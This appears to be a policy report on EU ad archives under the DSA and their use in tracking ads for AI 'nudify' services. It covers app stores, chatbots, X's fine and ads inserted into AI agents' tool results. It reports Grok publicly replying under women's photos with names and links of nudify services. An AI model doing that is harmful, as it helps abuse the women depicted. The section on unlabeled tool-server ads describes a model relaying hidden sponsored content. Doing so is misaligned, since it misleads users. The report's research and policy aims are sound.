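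Users who get no answer may turn to a paid app or learn to make the images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues were able to track 71 named users who began posting images after taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had earlier been in contact with people who shared guides or tools. Such guides may compete with nudify apps more than they promote them. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 30% of reactions to links for commercial nudify products were negative.

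The institute found at least 36 nudify bots on the messaging app Telegram, and two public channels, each with about 74,000 members, where people share the results. Customers can order and pay inside Telegram, so these sales don't appear in website traffic figures. The institute could not see into private Telegram groups or WhatsApp conversations, and it warns that its figures for these apps are too low.

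### Why the archives hold so few paid posts

YouTube sent the ten largest sites more visitors than any other social platform. The institute found many videos there that promoted particular nudify apps, and Patane found 25 channels that offered discount codes or explained how to install such an app. On TikTok, a few accounts said they received free credits for every video they posted about a service.

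Posts like these belong in the EU archives if somebody pays for them and the creator declares it. Article 26(2) of the DSA requires platforms to let creators make this declaration. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat have archive sections for declared posts, but ÖIAT found them practically unusable. Creators seldom declare their paid posts, and the platforms don't enforce the duty to declare them. The existing entries don't make clear what the creator was promoting or who paid. Google has no such section, although YouTube creators can label their paid partnerships.

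Stricter enforcement of the rules on declaring paid posts would add many ordinary endorsements to the archives but probably few for AI abuse services. A creator who declares a paid post for a nudify app tells the platform that he is promoting something it bans. Somebody who earns a couple of free credits for promoting an app may not think of himself as paid.

### App stores and chatbots

In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project tested how easily the app stores lead people to nudify apps. Using new accounts, it entered seven search terms in Apple's and Google's stores and tried the top ten results for each. Apple's store returned 46 different apps, of which 18 could undress women in photos. Google's returned 49, of which 20 could. The apps had 483 million downloads between them, but that figure includes downloads by people who used them only for ordinary photo editing.

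In three of the seven searches of Apple's store, the first result was an ad for a nudify app. Google's store showed a row of sponsored apps in two searches, and some of those apps were among the most explicit in the test. Both stores also suggested searches as the researchers typed, and several suggestions led to more nudify apps.

Both stores count as very large platforms under the DSA, so their archives should include the ads they show in the EU. They wouldn't include the suggestions or the unpaid results, which can also change quickly. The institute found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. Without the researchers' notes, outsiders could not tell that the results had changed.

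Chatbots may also direct people to AI abuse services. The institute asked six of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. But Patane found cases on X where users asked questions under photos of women and Grok replied with the names of such services and links to them. Patane could not tell whether the people asking were customers or promoters. Grok's replies on X are public, but only the user and the company can see an answer in a private chat.

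### Ads that AI agents read

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing products. Many agents reach outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. When an agent searches for laptops with a shopping tool, the tool's operator can add a paid item to the results. The agent's language model then writes the user's answer from those results, and it may include the ad but leave out the label that marks it as one.

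In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads on 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%), and 226 of these returned ads in response to test queries. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit label such as "sponsored", and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The researchers didn't study whether any of the ads were for AI abuse services, so at present tool servers are only a place where ads for those services could appear.

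An archive would be hard to build here because no single large company acts as the intermediary. ChatGPT shows ads separately, below its answers, according to the only audit Pouryousef and colleagues know of. Article 39 of the DSA will require ChatGPT to keep an archive, but it doesn't apply to the operator of a small tool. Pouryousef and colleagues found 173 ad networks aimed at AI agents, but when they could tell who had placed an ad, it was usually the operator. This may partly reflect their method, since operators' own ads were the easiest to identify.

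One proposal is to give each paid item in a tool's results a standard label showing the advertiser, the reason the item was selected and the link's true destination. The user's software could then display the label regardless of what the model wrote. This would help the user, but outsiders would still have to collect the ads themselves.

Collecting these ads seems feasible, because a tool that receives the same query twice returns almost the same ads. The overlap between the two responses (ads in both divided by ads in at least one) averaged 0.94. But another 159,724 servers required credentials, so the researchers could not see what ads those return.

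## What would a better archive contain, and is the law moving towards it?

The DSA already requires more of ad archives than most platforms provide. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, has used that power since late 2025 to push for better archives.

### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €35 million was for X's ad archive. The rest was for blue check marks that misled users about which accounts X had verified, and for restricting researchers' access to public data. The Commission did not publish its decision, but the US House Judiciary Committee released the text in January 2026, according to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read in detail how the Commission interprets Article 39.

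X's archive offered only one file per advertiser, country and period. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) concluded that people must be able to search by all the information Article 39 lists for an ad, including its content, who paid for it and which groups it targeted. On that reading, a journalist who has heard of a nudify app but doesn't know its name should be able to search X's archive for its ads.

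Every file also took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive. The Commission's tests showed that the user's browser had to check 100 times, at two-second intervals, whether the file was ready, even if it was empty. When the testers made the browser check faster, they got the same file in about 15 seconds. X blamed its technical architecture but confirmed that the delay was part of the design. A researcher checking 1,000 advertisers in all 27 member states, one file after another, would have needed 62 days, compared with less than five days at 15 seconds a file.

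The Commission also relied on a study by Bouchaud, which searched X's archive for a random sample of 250 ads that 151 people in France had seen on X between September 2023 and April 2024. The archive was missing 42% of them, largely because it had lost the ads of suspended or deleted accounts. Mozilla's testers had found every X ad they looked for, possibly because they searched a day after seeing the ads, when few of the accounts would have been suspended or deleted.

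The Commission found a similar loss in its own test. On 7 May 2024 the archive listed more than 260 ads that one large advertiser had run in Germany. On 13 June it listed none for the same period, although some of the ads were less than a year old. Like the bug that hid deleted Pages' ads in Facebook's political archive, this flaw would probably hide the ads of AI abuse services in particular.

X argued that the Commission had never explained what an archive should look like and that other platforms' archives had similar limits. The Commission replied that the DSA allows it to issue guidelines but doesn't require it to, and that one company's failings don't excuse another's. The second reply gives Google and Snapchat reason for concern, because their archives can't be searched by an ad's content either. According to ÖIAT, the Commission had made no finding against either archive by April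 2026.

X also pointed out that independent auditors had reached a positive conclusion about its archive. But the same auditors had reported that they couldn't get the API to work. The DSA makes platforms pay for these yearly audits, and in this one the auditors missed or excused a failure that the Commission considered a breach in its own right.

In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to fix the problems. The plan had to include another independent audit, this time of whether X carried it out. X faces further penalties if it does not follow the plan.

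### What TikTok promised

According to Lacourt's *European Commission preliminarily findings* (2025), the Commission had provisionally found in May 2025 that the public could not search TikTok's archive properly. TikTok offered to fix the problems, and the Commission accepted its commitments and closed the case without a fine on the same day it fined X.

TikTok agreed to show each ad as it appears in users' feeds, including the web address the ad links to, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. It also promised to add new information within 24 hours, disclose targeting criteria and demographic totals, and improve its search. The commitments bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

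The deadlines ran from two to twelve months. ÖIAT found that TikTok had implemented nothing by April 2026, but only the earliest deadlines could have passed by then. The last one falls around now, in December 2026, and there seems to have been no public test since ÖIAT's. Anyone can do a first check by opening a recent ad in TikTok's archive and seeing whether the entry includes the link. Even if TikTok has kept all its promises, researchers elsewhere won't benefit because, according to NetLab UFRJ's *TikTok*, the archive covers only ads shown in the EU and the UK.

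AliExpress has made similar binding commitments, which also cover advertising, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*.

### The case against Meta

The Commission's provisional finding against Meta over scam ads, on 3 December 2026, concerns the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, not the company's ad archive. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the EU, and Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk.

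The evidence included public material from third parties, Meta's answers to official questions, and complaints that regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria had passed on. The announcement doesn't specify the third-party material, so it is unclear how much came from the Ad Library.

The European consumer organization BEUC had also sent evidence gathered by 13 consumer groups. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, said in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that Meta "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal". This could mean that Meta dismissed 43% of the reports or took down 43% of the ads. Either way, at least two in five of the reported ads stayed up.

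Meta said it "firmly" rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that in the past year it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, and that it already uses advertiser verification, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta could have removed that many ads, about 435,000 a day, and users could still have seen the millions that the Commission says they saw.

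Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its yearly revenue. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

For archives, the most important part of the case is the Commission's view that Meta should know who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers. The risk rules could therefore lead to identity checks, which Article 39 doesn't mention. But the rules wouldn't necessarily make the verified names public, and the case covers scams rather than nudify ads. If Meta verified everyone who advertises in the EU, some unverified advertising would probably move to other countries, as it did after Taiwan's law.

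### ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox

The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to its list of very large platforms and search engines on 31 August 2026, bringing the total to 28, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service on the list. All three will have to publish an archive of any ads they show in the EU.

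This duty begins for ChatGPT in January 2027, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). By then OpenAI will have been showing ads in Europe for about four months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced ads in 31 countries for users of the free and cheapest plans. It says advertisers can target places and "custom audiences" but doesn't mention an archive. Ads that end before January may never enter an archive.

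ChatGPT refused to list nudify apps for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, but its ad system is separate, so the refusal doesn't show which ads that system would accept. An ad archive would be the simplest way for outsiders to find out.

Reddit's archive will be less useful for studying AI abuse services, because it won't include users' referral links unless they declare them as commercial.

### What to add

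The DSA's list of required information would need several additions before outsiders could use an archive to judge enforcement. Some are already partly law.

| Addition | Gap it would close | Position in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Search of an ad's full text | Google's and Snapchat's archives are useless without a name or address | Required, on the Commission's reading |
| Verified identities | Advertisers can enter "ddd" as the payer | Suggested to Meta as a protection against scams |
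| The client behind a reseller | One agency's name can fill both fields | Article 39 requires the name, but platforms accept whatever the advertiser enters |
| Landing address and a dated copy of the page | TikTok omitted the address, and no archive keeps the page | TikTok has promised the address |
| Dated removal notices | Outsiders can't tell whether a removal cut an ad short | The notice must give reasons but no date |
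| Counts of rejected ads | The first review is invisible | Platforms publish only broad totals, in separate reports |
| Independent completeness checks | Nobody knows how many ads are missing | X's plan must include an audit |
| Restricted access to removed ads | Outsiders can't check whether a removal was right | Article 39(3) keeps the content out of the archive |

Of these, full-text search would do most to help people find services they haven't heard of. ÖIAT recommends that the Commission make it a minimum requirement and treat name-only search as insufficient. The search should also cover words in images and speech, because nudify ads may have little written text. An auditor could easily test it by searching for distinctive phrases from 100 ads known to be in the archive and counting how many of those ads come back.

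Verified identities would be more useful if each entry also included the company's registration number. Searching for that number would find all the Pages a company uses, even if their names have nothing in common. An investigator who traced a nudify ad on Meta to a company could then search Google's archive for the same number.

A better archive would list the reseller in a separate field from the payer and the client. A new EU archive of political ads offers a model. It opened as a voluntary pilot on 12 October 2026 and has entries for an ad's sponsor, any entity that controls the sponsor, the payer, the amount spent and the origin of the money, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The extra field would do little unless the platform also verified the client, because a careless reseller could type "ddd"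 instead of the client's name.

The archive should record the final landing address, since some nudify ads lead to a site that redirects visitors to another. Websites also change or vanish, so the platform should save a copy of the page on the day its reviewers approve the ad. That copy would show what the reviewers could have seen and protect the platform from unfair blame if the advertiser changed the page later.

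With almost no extra work, platforms could add to each removal notice the number of the matching entry in the EU's Transparency Database. Outsiders could then look up when the platform made its decision and see whether the ad was still running.

Counts of rejected ads can overstate how many ads a platform stops. In another invented example, a platform reports that its first review rejected 99,000 nudify ads and that 1,000 ran, an apparent success rate of 99%. But if advertisers submitted each rejected ad 90 times on average, the platform rejected only 1,100 different ads, so the review stopped 1,100 of 2,100, or 52%. If the 1,000 ads that ran were altered versions of rejected ads, the platform ultimately stopped only 100 of 1,100. Platforms should therefore count different ads as well as submissions, and report how many rejected advertisers later got an ad through.

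Even good counts would come from the platform, so somebody else has to check them. ÖIAT recommends regular comparisons between the ads people see and the entries in the archive. For ordinary ads the sample need not be large. If an archive is about 90% complete, an auditor can estimate the share to within three percentage points from

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385 ads.

Nudify ads are so rare that volunteers would struggle to collect 385 of them. Because the platform charges for ads, an auditor with legal access to its billing records could draw the sample from those instead. She could draw a second sample from suspended accounts, where X's archive failed. She would need a regulator's backing and should answer to the regulator rather than to the platform.

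A better archive should give different groups different levels of access to removed ads. Everyone could see the dates, reach and reason for removal. Approved researchers could also see the content and the advertiser's name in a closed computing environment, and judge whether the platform had cited the right rule. Only police and bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children should see sexual images of children. Researchers may already be able to request some removed ads under Article 40, but they have to apply separately for each project, and the process has so far been slow.

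### Objections to fuller archives

A fuller archive could act as a directory of AI abuse services, since someone looking for a nudify app could run the same searches as a journalist and get the same links. But they already have easier ways to find one, such as ordinary search results, and Meta's archive has offered keyword search and links for years. Nobody has published a measure of how many customers arrive through an archive, though data on which websites send visitors to nudify services might reveal it.

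An archive can reduce this risk by showing the landing address as plain text instead of a working link, and by hiding it from the public once the platform removes the ad. Leaving addresses out altogether would protect few people, because the ad itself contains the link, and it would make ads harder to group by the service they promote.

The objection about illegal images is harder to answer, because an archive that kept more ads for longer would lead to more cases like the child abuse imagery that stayed visible in Meta's archive, where it exposed the children again. Every entry should have a report button, and the platform should hide the content from the public as soon as it confirms a report. The platform could keep a digital fingerprint of the image so that software can recognize copies without anyone having to look at the picture.

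Restricted access doesn't fully protect the women whose photos appear in nudify ads. They never agreed to let researchers see the images, and each additional viewer may add to the harm. A closed research environment could blur people by default and record who removes the blurring. For most questions about enforcement, researchers need the ad's text and landing page more than the picture.

Fuller disclosure could harm small advertisers. A person who sells pottery from home might have to publish her legal name, and a provider of abortion care could attract harassment. The DSA already requires a name for each advertiser, so accurate disclosure would mostly affect people who now give vague names. Platforms could verify an address without publishing it, and the archive could show only the town or country. The archive could also show spending as ranges, since competitors could exploit exact figures.

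Removal notices pose a greater danger to legitimate businesses because platforms make mistakes, as Facebook often did when it marked ads as political. A public notice linking a harmless photo editor's name to a rule against sexual exploitation could ruin the business. The archive should withhold the advertiser's name from the public until the period for an appeal has passed, and correct the record if the platform reverses its decision. Approved researchers could see both the original and corrected records, which would let them count wrongful removals.

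Detailed records might also help offenders learn what gets caught. Advertisers already learn a lot from their own rejections, but an archive would also let them compare other advertisers' removed ads with ads that stayed up. That risk is a good reason to name the rule in a notice without describing the signal that triggered the removal, and to publish counts of rejected ads every few months instead of daily. There is little reason to hide dates or counts altogether, since neither shows an offender how to change an ad.

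Platforms might respond to heavier duties by giving up a type of advertising, as Meta and Google did with political ads in the EU. The EU's new archive of political ads may record where a campaign's money comes from, but it won't contain new ads from either company unless they return to the market. A similar withdrawal from commercial advertising is unlikely, because those ads are most of Meta's business. But a company could limit a better archive to the countries that require it, as TikTok does with its current one.

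### Extending the records beyond ads

App stores are the most promising place to try a similar record. When a nudify app disappears from Apple's or Google's store, outsiders usually can't tell whether the store removed it or the developer withdrew it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran into this problem with the apps that disappeared between its two searches.

A public removal record could contain the app's name, its developer, its listing and removal dates, the rule it broke and its approximate number of downloads. It would also need the date of each version, because some developers changed their apps after Apple had approved them. If the record showed which version introduced an app's undressing feature, outsiders could tell whether Apple missed the feature in its first review or was slow to detect a later change.

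Such a record would let investigators see whether a banned developer had come back with another app, and let ad platforms reject ads for apps that a store had banned. It would be of little use to customers looking for these apps, since the store would no longer carry them. Developers whom a store had punished by mistake would face the same risk as wrongly punished advertisers, so the record should use the same delay for appeals. Apps are also fewer than ads and change less often, which makes a complete record cheaper to keep.

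It would still leave out apps the store rejected before publication, so outsiders would need counts of those apps, like the counts for ads. It would also leave out services that work only as websites, including the 181 in the institute's study.

AI companies' enforcement against misuse is harder to archive publicly than ads. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators may refuse a request, suspend a user or cut off a business that builds its product on their model. The public has a strong claim to inspect ads because they are addressed to strangers, but a user's request to a chatbot is private and may contain confessions, medical details or photos of other people. Publishing the content of even clear violations would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

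Most of what an archive does for ads therefore can't be done for individual users. Companies could publish totals, such as the number of accounts suspended under each rule, how many their own software detected, how long detection took and how many suspensions they reversed after an appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish reports about misuse they have stopped, but each company chooses which cases to describe. Totals in a common format would let outsiders compare companies, although a high number could mean a lot of misuse or good detection.

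Business customers are more like advertisers. If an AI company cuts off a developer for running a nudify app, it could enter the developer's verified name and the broken rule in a record open to other companies and approved researchers. An app store or ad platform could then check new applicants against it. Part of this system already exists, since Meta shares the web addresses of nudify sites with other companies through Lantern. But the record would miss services that run freely available models on their own computers, because no AI company can cut them off.

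It would be difficult to test whether such an archive was complete. Volunteers can record the ads in their feeds, but nobody outside an AI company can sample other people's requests. Researchers can send test requests and see which ones the company refuses, but this measures refusals and not suspensions. An auditor inside the company would have to check the rest.

The DSA may eventually cover some of this for ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's duty to assess risks could extend beyond the search function to the chat service as a related system, though the Commission hasn't settled the question. If it does, OpenAI would have to assess how the chat service could help people abuse others and show how it addresses that risk. The DSA has no public record of individual enforcement decisions designed for this purpose, so outsiders would depend mainly on OpenAI's published assessments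 and audits.
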